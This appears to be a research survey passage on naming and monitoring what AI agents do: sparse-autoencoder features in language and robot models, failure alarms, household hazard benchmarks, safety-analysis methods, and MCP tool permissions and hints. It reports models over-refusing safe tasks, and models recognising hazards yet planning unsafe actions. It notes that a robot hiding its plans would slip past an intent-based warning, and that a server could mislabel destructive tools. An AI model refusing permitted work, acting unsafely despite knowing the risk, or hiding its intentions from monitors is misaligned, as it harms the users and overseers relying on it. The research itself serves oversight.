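Affordance detectors describe a robot's surroundings. Researchers who examine the neural network that controls the robot face a similar choice of vocabulary. They can name a feature by the inputs that activate it, such as "metal spoon", or by what it makes the network do, such as "press the button". The second kind of name is closer to an affordance, although it describes part of the agent rather than an action that the surroundings make possible.

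### Sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the network represents more things than the layer has numbers, so each number carries parts of several of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to separate these things. It approximates the list of activations x as a sum:

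x ≈ b + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₘuₘ

Each u is a feature, which is a fixed direction in the space of activations. Each a is a number that measures how active that feature is, with 0 meaning off, and b is a constant. Training minimizes

(squared error of the approximation) + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

where λ sets the penalty for activity. The penalty keeps most features off at any moment. When Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, studied language models this way, fewer than 60 features were active at a time, out of as many as 131,000.

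*Steering LLMs?* treats an autoencoder's encoder, which calculates the feature activations, as a detector and its decoder, which reconstructs the input, as a generator. A feature's name can describe either what it detects or what it generates. *Llama Scope* (2024) uses the term "encoder view" for studying which inputs activate a feature. Training uses no verbal descriptions, so someone has to name the features afterwards.

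### Two ways to name a feature

To name a feature by its inputs, researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record the passages where the feature is most active. Another language model then reads some of these passages and describes what they have in common. Paulo and colleagues used ten million tokens (words or pieces of words) and chose 40 passages for each feature.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this procedure with two ways of naming features by their effects. VocabProj, which needs no input text, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next words. The result shows which words the feature promotes or suppresses. TokenChange runs 32 short random passages through the model, forces the feature to a high value, and finds the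 words whose scores change most. A language model then turns either method's list of words into a description. TokenChange gives better evidence of cause and effect because it intervenes in the model and measures the result.

Some features are much easier to name by their effects than by their inputs. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, that makes the model write words associated with reputation. They found no simple description of the inputs that activate it. A language model given a description of the feature scored only 0.6, where 1 is perfect, at judging which texts would activate it. The feature is active when a word about reputation is likely to come next, but many different texts can lead up to such a word. Predicting which texts do would require repeating much of the model's own calculation.

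### Which names are more accurate?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of about 12,000 features and neurons from four language models. In the input test, a language model read a description and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature was more active, on average, for the first five sentences than for the other five.

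In the steering test, the researchers set the feature to high values while the model continued openings such as "I think". They did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Input names generally did better on the input test, and effect names did better on the steering test. For one group of Gemma-2 features, input names passed the steering test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the two effect methods, VocabProj and TokenChange. Combining input and effect evidence usually did best on both tests. For the same features, input names passed the input test about 57% of the time, and adding the words from either effect method raised this to 67%. The exception was a more elaborate input method, which writes several descriptions and keeps the one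 that best predicts the feature's activity. It passed the input test 90% of the time for neurons in a Llama model, slightly more than any combination.

The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the effect description was a more general version of the input description. In another 23% they covered different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear connection. One feature is active in sentences about business competition and promotes words about war, which suggests that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war". A description that combines input and effect has the same form as a hazard, since it gives both the circumstances and the response. An overseer would learn more from "metal in the microwave leads to pressing start" than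 from either half.

Naming a feature by its inputs also requires data that activates it. In some of the Gemma-2 autoencoders, up to 29% of features seemed dead because nothing in the test data activated them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used effect descriptions to write new prompts, which activated 62% of the sampled dead features from one part of the model and 9% of those from another. Effect descriptions therefore have an advantage for safety, because a feature that matters only in rare, dangerous situations could easily look dead in ordinary data.

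### Effects that change with context

Naming a feature by its effect is less useful if the effect varies. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, switched off the same feature in many contexts and measured how the scores for the next word changed. The changes rarely followed a consistent pattern.

Features for stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had more orderly effects than features for operations such as copying an earlier word. This makes sense, because the effect of a copying feature depends on which word it copies. A list of the words such a feature promotes would probably miss what it does. Similarly, a robot might have a feature for "use whatever the owner pointed at", which could be harmless with a towel but dangerous with bleach.

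Hoang and colleagues also note that a feature with a clear description can have a weak or unexpected effect. They recommend separating what a feature detects, whether it matters to the model's output, and how its effects vary.

### Features that move a robot arm

Pi0 and similar robot controllers are vision-language-action models. They output movements instead of words, so researchers can't interpret a feature by reading the words it makes the model produce. But these models usually start out as vision-language models, and their internal components keep some connection to words.

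*Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (Häon, Stocking and colleagues, 2025) uses that connection to name individual neurons by the words they promote. The researchers then held groups of neurons with names such as "fast" or "slow" at a fixed value. In simulated household tasks with OpenVLA, an openly available robot model, the arm moved 28% further on average with "fast" neurons than with "slow" ones. On a real arm running a version of Pi0, "slow" neurons made the arm slower and "low" neurons kept it lower. But "fast" and "high" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm already moved fast and high by default. The researchers warn that neurons named "up" in one context may behave differently in another.

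In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) chose features without using words. They found key moments in the robot arm's path, such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object, and looked for features whose activity changed at those moments. They then switched off one feature at a time and measured how often the robot still completed its task. Pi0.5 has one part that processes images and language and another that generates movements. The ranges below cover different layers of each part.

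| Part of the model | Nothing switched off | Feature tied to an event | Feature active throughout the task | Random feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
| Pi0.5, images and language | about 97% | 94.2–96.0% | 94.0–96.7% | 95.8–96.3% |
| Pi0.5, movement | 96.4% | 0–15.2% | 0–0.2% | 73.0–95.7% |

In OpenVLA, features' links to events helped identify which features mattered. In the movement part of Pi0.5, switching off almost any highly active feature stopped the robot from working. This shows that such a feature is important for moving, but not that it is responsible for grasping or releasing. Jin and colleagues say the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

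A robot's behaviour can also change without affecting its success rate. Increasing one feature's activity by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and another feature in a similar task added 7.2 cm. The robot completed every trial. One of these features came from the random sample, not the ranking. An overseer who checked only whether the bowl reached the plate would have missed the difference, which could matter if the bowl held hot soup.

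### Sensible names without effects

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, trained more than 520 sparse autoencoders on five robot models and found features for 79 concepts, covering motions, objects and space. They chose features that were more active in tasks involving a concept than in other tasks. In 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task, removing a single feature had no effect on the robot's success, probably because other features carry the same concept and can make up for the missing one. An overseer therefore couldn't rely on one named feature to control the robot, though the lack of an effect doesn't prove that the concept is irrelevant.

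Information can also be present in a network without guiding its actions. Grant and colleagues could tell from the late layers of each model, with over 99% accuracy, what type of instruction the robot had received, such as a normal or a negated one. Yet when they told Pi0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 97% of 30 trials. An overseer who found a feature that responds to negated instructions might wrongly conclude that the robot would obey them.

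Another experiment suggests that some object labels are wrong. The researchers recorded a model's internal activity during one task and inserted it during a different task in a different scene. Excluding near ties, Pi0.5's movements matched the recorded task more closely than the current one 99.6% of the time. On a real robot arm, the researchers then moved the original object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position. The activity had seemed to mean "pick up the toy", but it worked more like "go to this spot". Both labels fit the data as long as the toy stayed in one place.

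### Separating states from decisions

The closest study to a direct use of both vocabularies is by Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. Before examining any features, they wrote a list of state concepts, such as "bowl grasped", and decision concepts, such as "gripper closing next". A feature received a name only if it scored high enough on two measures:

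precision = share of the feature's active moments at which the concept is true

recall = share of the concept's moments at which the feature is active

Suppose a feature is active at 100 moments, and the gripper closes next after 96 of them. If the gripper closes 400 times in total, precision is 96% and recall is 24%. The feature's name also had to stay accurate in new episodes.

For decision concepts, the researchers checked whether forcing the feature on produced the named movement. In OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in which the arm made the named movement rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while forcing on random features at the same strength didn't steer the arm.

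The two kinds of name are most useful together. If a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, a person watching can't tell whether the error was in locating the bowl or in timing the grip. If the feature named "gripper closing next" is active and the one named "gripper near bowl" is not, the error was probably in the timing. With state names alone, the overseer would know only that the gripper wasn't near the bowl.

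These results are more encouraging than earlier ones. Ahmed and colleagues report that a previous study classed at most one in ten features of such models as general, and the rest as tied to a few episodes or scenes. They attribute the difference partly to analysing each part of the input separately instead of averaging the parts first. The number of usable names an overseer has therefore depends on the method as well as on the robot.

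### Warnings before something goes wrong

Ahmed and colleagues used their named features to build an alarm for failing attempts. For Pi0.5, the alarm's AUROC was 0.991, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failing attempt higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5. An alarm using all the activations had an AUROC of 0.988 and raised twice as many false alarms.

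But a robot can fail without acting unsafely, as when it drops a potato, and it may act unsafely while succeeding at its task, as when it switches on a microwave with a spoon inside. An equally accurate alarm for unsafe acts could still be hard to use, because such acts may be rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unsafe episodes and goes off in 5% of safe ones. If one episode in 1,000 is unsafe, the overseer would get more than 50 false alarms for every correct one.

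Identifying the type of failure is also harder than detecting a failure. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) describes a system that predicts whether a robot will fail and how. When its alarm first went off, its top prediction of the failure type was right 41% of the time for familiar tasks and 27% for new ones. The right answer was among its top three predictions 76% of the time for familiar tasks and 66% for new ones.

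No study seems to report error rates for predicting from an agent's internal activity that it is about to choose a harmful act. *Successful but Unsafe* (2026) comes close, but it predicts collisions, and it uses signals from the agents' outputs rather than features inside their networks. For agents finding their way through simulated buildings, these signals predicted collisions with an AUROC between 0.301 and 0.673. Distance to nearby surfaces, a simple relation between the agent and its surroundings, was a better predictor, with an AUROC between 0.759 and 0.832 on one set of routes. Most collisions are presumably accidents, so this result may not apply to harm that follows from what an agent is trying to do.

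*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined a driving model's internal predictions about other vehicles in near-collisions and corrected the mistaken ones. The model could then recover its plan and even avoid the collision. This is good evidence that descriptions of surrounding objects can matter for safety, if the agent's decisions depend on them.

Vo and Phung found a weaker connection between internal activity and action. They showed three robot models about 1,500 videos of household accidents, such as a robot starting a kitchen fire. Activity in the parts that process images and language changed most sharply when the harm became visible, while the part that generates actions responded less. The models' first predicted movements were mostly towards the harm. But much of the internal change was a response to motion and other visual changes in the videos. The study also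 didn't compare the predicted movements with those for calm scenes, so it can't show that the models recognized danger and ignored it.

Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Dict*, tried to stop harmful actions before the robot carried them out. Their system looks inside the network for concepts, mostly objects and people such as "gasoline", "knife" and "child". Each concept i has a harm weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and the danger score is

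s = Σ wᵢ |zᵢ|

where zᵢ measures how strongly the concept is present. If the score passes a threshold, the system weakens the riskiest concepts. Wen and colleagues report that this reduced the success rate of attacks by more than 70%. That figure measures the detection and the correction together, so it doesn't show how often the warning itself was wrong.

Object labels can miss what an agent does with the objects. One of the sentences used to teach the system "gasoline" is about moving a can away from a heater for safety. Carrying the can towards the heater would involve the same objects and might get a similar score. One test instruction is to put a metal mug in a microwave and close it, where the danger comes from the combination. A score that adds separate weights for "mug" and "microwave" has no term for that combination, so taking the mug out could look as dangerous as putting it in.

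### What researchers can discover depends on what they can change

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general explanation for many of these problems. They distinguish three questions: whether a feature's activity goes together with an action, whether changing the feature changes the action, and whether the action would have been different on one particular occasion. Evidence that answers one question doesn't necessarily answer the next. Input names usually rest on evidence about the first question, and tested effect names on evidence about the second. After an accident, an overseer often wants an answer to the third.

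They also argue that what researchers can identify depends on how they can interact with a model. Their example is two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. Nobody can tell them apart by looking at or weighing them, but a magnet shows the difference. Similarly, moving the toy in Grant and colleagues' experiment distinguished "toy" from "this spot".

Joshi and colleagues, citing Gibson, call these possibilities for discovery "affordances". They are using the word for actions open to a researcher, such as switching off a feature in a model, whereas elsewhere in this subject it refers to actions open to the agent, such as a robot starting a fire in a kitchen.

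Their argument also limits what steering can prove. If forcing a feature on makes a robot move slowly, that doesn't show that the robot normally uses the feature to control its speed, or that no other feature could have the same effect. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of AI models, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported.

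### From influence to tendency

An effect name therefore tells an overseer about a possible influence, not a tendency. For a feature that makes the kitchen robot press start, we can write

P(press) = P(on) × P(press | on) + P(off) × P(press | off)

Steering estimates P(press | on), but the estimate may be wrong because researchers usually force a feature to a high value and hold it there, which might never happen in normal use. Steering also gives no information about P(on), the probability that the feature is active.

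Suppose two robots each have a feature that makes them press start 95% of the time when it is on, and neither presses start when it is off. Among 1,000 kitchens with metal in the microwave, the feature comes on in two for the first robot and 900 for the second. The first robot would make about two dangerous starts and the second 855, but a steering test would give the same result for both.

To estimate the tendency, the overseer would have to record how often the feature comes on by itself in dangerous situations and what the robot then does. The decision features that Ahmed and colleagues found are the most promising for this, because their names come from what the robot did next in ordinary episodes as well as from steering. An overseer could also estimate a tendency by counting the robot's actions, but features could provide evidence about actions the robot never took. If the owner takes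 the spoon out just in time, a log of actions would show nothing wrong, but a feature for "pressing start next" might show that the robot had been about to start the microwave.

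## Tests of whether agents recognise household hazards

Safety tests for household robots have to define danger precisely enough for a program to mark the answers, so their definitions are good evidence about which terms an overseer needs. Four recent tests all add actions, properties, relations or kinds of hazard to object labels, and their designers tested what happens without some of these additions.

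### Safe and unsafe twins

Farag and colleagues list 41 causes of harm in five groups: fire, electrical hazards, damage to objects, injury and poor hygiene. Each cause combines an action with the kinds of object involved and usually their properties, such as wiping a hot stove burner with a cloth.

The researchers started from simulated homes in an existing dataset. To make an unsafe version, they copied a home and changed the relevant properties, for example by making a burner hot. For the matching safe version, they either kept the original home or changed the same properties to remove the danger. The proposed action, such as wiping the burner with a cloth, is the same in both versions.

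Both twins have the same object labels, so a model given only the labels and the proposed action would do no better than guessing on a test made of such pairs. Labels and an action are enough for only four of the 41 causes: putting an electronic device in an appliance, putting an electronic device in the fridge, putting something sharp on a floor or seat, and putting soap on the floor.

This procedure produced 732,370 combinations of a home and an action. The researchers kept 500 safe and 500 unsafe ones, choosing examples that differed from each other as much as possible. They chose the safe and unsafe examples separately, so an example's twin may not be in the test. The scores therefore don't directly measure how often a model can tell twins apart.

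### From single actions to whole plans

Farag and colleagues asked nine language models whether each of the 1,000 actions was safe, using a prompt that listed several types of hazard to consider. The models also had to plan 243 household tasks, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast. The tasks took about 22 steps on average. Each home had about 12 potential hazards. About five could arise during the task, and the rest were things the robot might leave unsafe at the end, such as a stove that was still on. A plan was a safe success if it completed the task without causing any hazard. The table shows five of the models.

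| Model | Unsafe actions judged unsafe | Safe actions judged safe | Safe successes without safety advice | Safe successes with the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 99.2% | 77.3% | 35.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.4% | 78.6% | 25.9% | 63.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.4% | 84.0% | 25.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 89.6% | 16.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.8% | 93.4% | 15.6% | 31.3% |

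For all five models, the best prompt combined examples of safe plans with written guidelines. For Gemini, Claude and GPT-4.1, it also included an instruction to check the plan for hazards before the simulator ran it. The figures come from single runs, and newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.1, might do better.

Qwen3-32B was the most accurate model on single actions, with 92.6% correct overall, but had the fewest safe successes of these five. Gemini caught almost every unsafe action, partly because it readily labelled actions unsafe. If one action in 100 were unsafe, a monitor with Gemini's error rates would raise about 23 false alarms for every correct alarm.

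Gemini's fall from 99.2% to 78.2% overstates the loss of safety, because failed tasks also lower the second figure. With the best prompt, 90.1% of its plans completed the task and 84.8% caused no hazard. A long plan also gives a model more chances to make a mistake. A model with an independent 99.2% chance of avoiding each of 12 hazards would avoid all of them about 91% of the time (0.992¹²). In 62% of Gemini's unsafe plans, the hazard was something left unsafe at the end. These hazards range from serious, such as a lit stove, to mild, such as an open drawer.

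More worryingly, only 37% of Gemini's plans were free of hazards when it had no safety advice, which is far too low to be explained by repeated chances to make a mistake. Gemini could recognize the dangers when asked about them, but often didn't take them into account when planning.

An overseer who wants to know how an agent will behave therefore can't rely on asking it about hazards. An agent could answer every question about microwaves correctly and still switch one on with a spoon inside. The answers show whether it can recognise hazards, but the plans are evidence of how it tends to act. A bad result on such questions is still useful, because an agent that can't recognise a hazard is unlikely to avoid it reliably.

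Asking a model to check its own plan doesn't always help either. When GPT-5-mini did so, the share of its plans that were free of hazards rose from 60.9% to 70.0%. But the share of tasks it completed fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, so it completed fewer tasks safely overall.

The models had a complete and accurate description of every object's properties, so better detectors would not have prevented these failures. The models needed to connect the properties with what they were about to do.

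### Hazards that depend on the next action

Sima and colleagues built this connection into their terms. They describe many household risks as "intent-conditioned negative affordances", such as a fragile object on a worktop that the robot plans to wipe. In simplified form, their test for such a risk is

h(b, a) = 1 if some safety rule matches both b and a, and 0 otherwise

where b is the recorded state of the room and a is the robot's intended next action.

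This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of a negative affordance. A robot holding a cloth can knock a glass off the worktop whether or not it plans to wipe there. Under this definition, there is no risk to report until the robot predicts that it will wipe there next. That avoids many unnecessary warnings, but a robot that predicted its actions wrongly, or hid its plans, would not trigger the warning in time.

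Sima and colleagues wrote the rules by having GPT-4o translate 20 general safety principles into the system's vocabulary and spending about an hour checking the results. Fourteen rules concern intended actions, and six concern lasting dangers such as a running tap. The rules cover about 80% of the 388 risks in IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks with ordinary instructions and hidden dangers.

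The researchers then ran versions of the system with parts missing. The table shows the results when Qwen3-VL-8B, a small vision-language model, planned the robot's actions. The first column of results covers precautions, such as wiping a dirty plate, that the robot had to take before a risky action. The second covers precautions, such as turning off a tap, that it had to take afterwards.

| Help given to the planner | Precautions taken before | Precautions taken after | Safe successes |
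|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 46.2% | 18.4% |
| Record of objects, properties and relations | 19.2% | 57.5% | 28.0% |
| The relevant safety rule, when a risk arises | 35.6% | 55.4% | 28.1% |
| Full system, with instructions for dealing with each risk | 46.8% | 89.4% | 48.7% |

Giving the planner the record of objects hardly changed how often it took precautions before a risky action, while giving it the rule that matched the intended action roughly doubled that rate. This is close to a test of object terms against negative affordances, and it suggests that negative affordances are better for warnings that must come before an action. But the rules also contained safety knowledge that the record lacked, so the kind of term may not explain the improvement. The two versions also had almost the same rate of safe success. The largest gain in safe success came from telling the planner how and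 when to deal with each danger.

Linking each rule to a specific action seemed to matter. In another run, the researchers replaced the exact match with a search for rules whose wording resembled a description of the whole scene, and safe successes fell from 48.7% to 24.0%. The larger GPT-4o reached 66.2% with the full system, compared with 35.3% on its own. In all these runs, the robot's own planner received the warnings, and an overseer might use them differently.

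### Hazards as regions of space

Sosa Guzmán and colleagues turn each of their hazardous pairs of objects, such as a cup of coffee and a laptop, into a region that the robot should keep out of. A vision-language model first names the two objects and picks one of five relations to avoid: above, below, inside, between or collision. Other software finds the objects in the image and uses a depth camera to locate them in the room. For "avoid above", it extends the laptop's shape upwards into a column. It then smooths the column into a field with density ρ(x) at each point x, and calculates

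Γ(x) = 1 + ln(ρ_ref / ρ(x)) / κ

where ρ_ref is the density at the edge of the region and κ controls how far the field's influence extends. Γ is below 1 inside the region, 1 at its edge and above 1 outside. The robot adjusts its path to keep a box around the cup outside the region.

In simulation, the robot completed 81.4% of its runs safely, compared with 51.7% for a method that only avoided collisions. These averages include three scenes without any hazard, where the simpler method always succeeded. In the three scenes with a hazard, the robot averaged 66% and the simpler method 3%.

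The researchers also tested whether GPT-4o, the vision-language model in these experiments, would refuse the right tasks. Every version of the system refused all 96 runs of tasks that were unsafe however the robot moved, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, but the versions differed in how often they wrongly refused other tasks. With the structured format, the model had to either refuse the task or name two objects and a relation between them to avoid.

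| Information about the scene | Answer format | Wrongly refused, avoidable hazard | Wrongly refused, no hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | ordinary prompt | 78 of 93 | 49 of 90 |
| Written description | structured | 24 of 93 | 30 of 90 |
| Image | structured | 0 of 93 | 0 of 90 |

The first and last rows used the same model and the same kind of image, so the difference came from how the model had to express its answer. The structured format may have helped by letting GPT-4o report a danger without refusing the task.

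Newer models benefited less consistently. In a separate comparison, GPT-6 never wrongly refused a task in either format. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed only 0.7% of hazards with an ordinary prompt but 23.6% with the structured format. A fixed vocabulary that helps one model can therefore hinder another. The five relations also can't express every danger. Sosa Guzmán and colleagues mention hazards that grow with time or depend on what the robot did earlier.

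### Naming a hazard and then ignoring it

In *ResponsibleRobotBench*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to label the hazard at each planning step with a much broader term: electrical, fire or chemical, human-related, or none. The benchmark has 23 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Ten are hazardous but can be done safely, eight have no hazard, and five are harmful requests that the robot should refuse. The researchers ran each task 100 times on each of five models, all now old, varying the positions of the objects.

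In two tasks, the hazard label did not reliably predict what the agent did. When the task involved cutting fruit near a person, GPT-4o mini, Qwen 72B and GPT-4o each identified the human-related hazard in all 100 episodes. GPT-4o mini and Qwen 72B never asked for help, and all their episodes ended unsafely. GPT-4o asked for help in 88 episodes and finished the task safely in 80. When the task was to light a candle with nothing flammable nearby, GPT-4o first predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 episodes, then lit the candle safely in all of them.

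In another task, the robot had to move a power strip before watering a plant. In one set of 100 episodes, GPT-4o mini recognized the electrical hazard every time. But in 52 of them, its first plan had the robot put the strip somewhere else without picking it up. All 52 episodes ended unsafely, and in 32 of them the robot still watered the plant. An overseer who saw the label "electrical hazard" and the action "move the power strip" might have thought the robot was dealing with the danger. An affordance display could have shown that the robot couldn't put the strip down yet because it wasn't holding it.

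Zhang and colleagues also removed general safety rules from the prompt in three tasks, and the rate of safe successes fell for four of the five models, by up to 13 percentage points. When more specific instructions emphasized avoiding the risk, for example by telling the robot to move flour away before lighting a candle, all three models tested ended more episodes safely. But GPT-4o's safe successes fell from 59% to 21% because it failed to complete the task more often.

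Qwen 7B never asked for help with the electrical tasks, but it completed 37% of them safely when asking for help was on its list of actions and 16% when it wasn't. If a list of affordances is part of an agent's instructions, changing the list may change how the agent uses its other options. An overseer should therefore test the agent again after adding or removing an action, even one that it never uses.

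### Failing parts and unsafe actions

Engineers faced a similar choice of terms long before household robots. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's components. For each one, the analyst lists the possible failures, their causes and their effects. The analyst then rates each failure's severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplies the three ratings. For the kitchen robot, one entry might be that the metal detector misses a spoon, which leads to a fire.

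Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has developed an alternative since 2004 called systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA). It starts with the commands that one part of a system gives to another, and considers four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The same method can be applied to a robot's actions:

| How an action can be unsafe | Example for a household robot |
|---|---|
| The robot doesn't take it when it should | leaves the stove on after cooking |
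| The robot takes it in the wrong circumstances | starts the microwave with metal inside |
| The robot takes it too early, too late or out of order | waters a plant before moving the power strip |
| The robot stops too soon or continues too long | heats a potato until it burns |

No component has to fail in any of these examples. A microwave that heats a spoon, for instance, is working as designed. A list of negative affordances can easily miss the hazard in the first row, because such a list contains harmful actions and leaving the stove on is a failure to act.

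Two small studies compare the methods by what they find. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both to a system that brakes a car automatically before a collision. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. According to their detailed list, 11 of the STPA hazards had no match in the FMEA results, and eight of the FMEA hazards had no match in the STPA results. (Their summary diagram gives nine instead of 11, apparently because 11 STPA entries match 13 FMEA entries.)

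Five of the eight hazards that only FMEA found involved software, although supporters of STPA often argue that FMEA misses software problems. STPA gave more detailed causes. Neither method found any hazards from human error, perhaps because the system needs little input from the driver. The study's main weakness is that one person carried out each analysis, so the differences could reflect the analysts more than the methods. Sulaman and colleagues wanted an independent comparison because STPA's developers had taken part in many earlier comparisons.

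In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015), 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. They worked in three groups of seven, and each group used a different method for each system. One method was fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back to the combinations of events that could cause it.

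| Method | Share of all safety requirements found | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23.1% | 88 minutes |

STPA found the most safety requirements, but it also took the longest. Per hour, it found about 23% of the requirements and FMEA about 21%, so extra time may explain much of its lead over FMEA. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted safety requirements rather than hazards, and had only three group reports for each method. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis. The percentages also leave out any requirement that all three methods missed.

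Analysing actions and analysing components seem to find different hazards, but the evidence is too thin to show that analysing actions finds more. In the car study, an analyst who used only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 hazards on the combined list, and one who used only FMEA would have missed 11. Someone writing rules for a household robot should probably go through its actions with STPA's four questions, then ask how its parts could fail, including the software that detects whether a spoon is metal.

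## Software agents: tools, permissions and what the agent does with them

A software agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that deletes a file or sends a payment, and the computer blocks any call the agent has no permission to make. An administrator has therefore usually written down much of what the agent can do before it starts work. For a household robot, someone has to estimate the affordances from its reach, its grip and the weight of the object, such as a pan. Written permissions remove most of that difficulty for software agents, but the overseer still has to find out what the agent does with them.

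### Storing permissions by object or by agent

Computer security has a standard way of writing down permissions, called the access matrix. It has a row for each agent and a column for each object, and each cell contains the actions that the agent may take on the object. A small company might have this one:

| | Customer file | Price list | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | read | read | nothing |
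| Billing agent | read, change | read | pay |
| Clean-up agent | delete | delete | nothing |

Large systems seldom store the whole table, because most of its cells would be empty. Some keep an access control list for each object. The customer file's list would show that the support agent may read the file, the billing agent may read and change it, and the clean-up agent may delete it. Others keep a capability list for each agent. The clean-up agent's list would show that it may delete the customer file and the price list.

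The two layouts contain the same facts, but each makes different questions easy to answer. The table shows how many lists someone would have to read to answer each question if the company grew to 200 agents and 50,000 objects.

| Question | Stored by object | Stored by agent |
|---|---|---|
| The customer file has disappeared. Which agents could have deleted it? | 1 | 200 |
| The clean-up agent is behaving oddly. What could it damage? | 50,000 | 1 |
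| Which agents can delete anything at all? | 50,000 | 200 |

An accident investigation usually starts from the object, while monitoring an agent starts from the agent. A company that needs to do both could keep both sets of lists, as long as it updates them together.

Overseers also need both vocabularies to understand an agent's permissions. To know that the clean-up agent can delete a customer file, an overseer needs the object label to identify the file and the action "delete" to know what the agent can do to it.

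The matrix is much less informative when one permission covers many actions. An agent that may run any command on a computer has a very short list, but an overseer learns even less from "can run any command" than from "can switch on an appliance". *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) proves that if an agent can run programs on a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can always predict whether the agent will run a program that does the same thing as a known dangerous one. With fixed limits on memory and running time, an algorithm could in principle work out the answer, but the calculation would usually take far too long.

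Permissions can also change, since some agents can grant permissions to others. Franco and Gershenson cite an older proof that, under weak assumptions, no general method can decide whether a system is safe, where safety concerns who could gain access to an object. In Apollo Research's terms, an agent's row in the matrix shows its contextual capabilities but not its reachable ones.

### Hints about what a tool does

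Many agents use tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A server program offers the tools, and a client, the software running the agent, passes the agent's calls to the server. Since March 2025, servers have been able to attach four optional hints to each tool. Model Context Protocol (2026), a blog post by the standard's maintainers, describes the hints as "a basic risk vocabulary". The table paraphrases the hints' definitions in the MCP schema and adds the blog post's examples of how a client could respond.

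| Hint | Meaning if true | Value if the hint is missing | What a client could do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | the tool doesn't change its environment | false | skip the request for confirmation |
| destructiveHint | the tool may make destructive changes, not only additions | true | show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | repeating the same call has no further effect | false | try again after a failure |
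| openWorldHint | the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does | true | check the output for untrusted content |

This vocabulary describes actions, but the hints aren't quite affordances. A tool for deleting files has the same hints whichever agent calls it, and whether the file is a temporary copy or the company's only list of customers. The list of tools is closer to a list of affordances, because the July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server show each caller only the tools that the caller has permission to use.

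The same specification advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling it. For a deletion, these would normally include the file's name, so a request for approval could give the action, its risk and the object. Some clients use the hints to decide whether to ask for approval, but according to the maintainers' post, none displayed them in the request itself in March 2026. There is therefore little experience of whether showing them helps people approve the right calls.

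The default values are cautious. If a server gives no hints, the client is supposed to assume that the tool can change or destroy things and contact the outside world. Affordance detectors have the opposite problem, because a missing entry makes a possible action look impossible. But many servers provide no hints, so a weather tool may look as dangerous as one that deletes files. Users who are asked to confirm every call to either tool may start approving everything without reading. Clients also differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

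A more basic problem is that the server supplies the hints about its own tools, so a malicious server could describe a destructive tool as read-only. When the hints were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another contributor, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers. The specification now requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The maintainers recommend relying on other controls, such as restrictions on network access, for anything that has to be guaranteed.

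The vocabulary may still grow. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to the hints in the July revision, but the protocol's page for a group that discusses them mentions six proposals for changes. The group's open questions include whether hints should be able to change between calls, and whether a few well-defined hints are better than a richer vocabulary. The group can make recommendations but can't change the standard.

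The maintainers suggest asking what a client would do differently because of any new hint. Designers of other oversight vocabularies could ask the same question. If knowing that a spoon is silver-coloured wouldn't change an overseer's decision, the display probably doesn't need to mention the colour.

### The same requests with and without a payment tool

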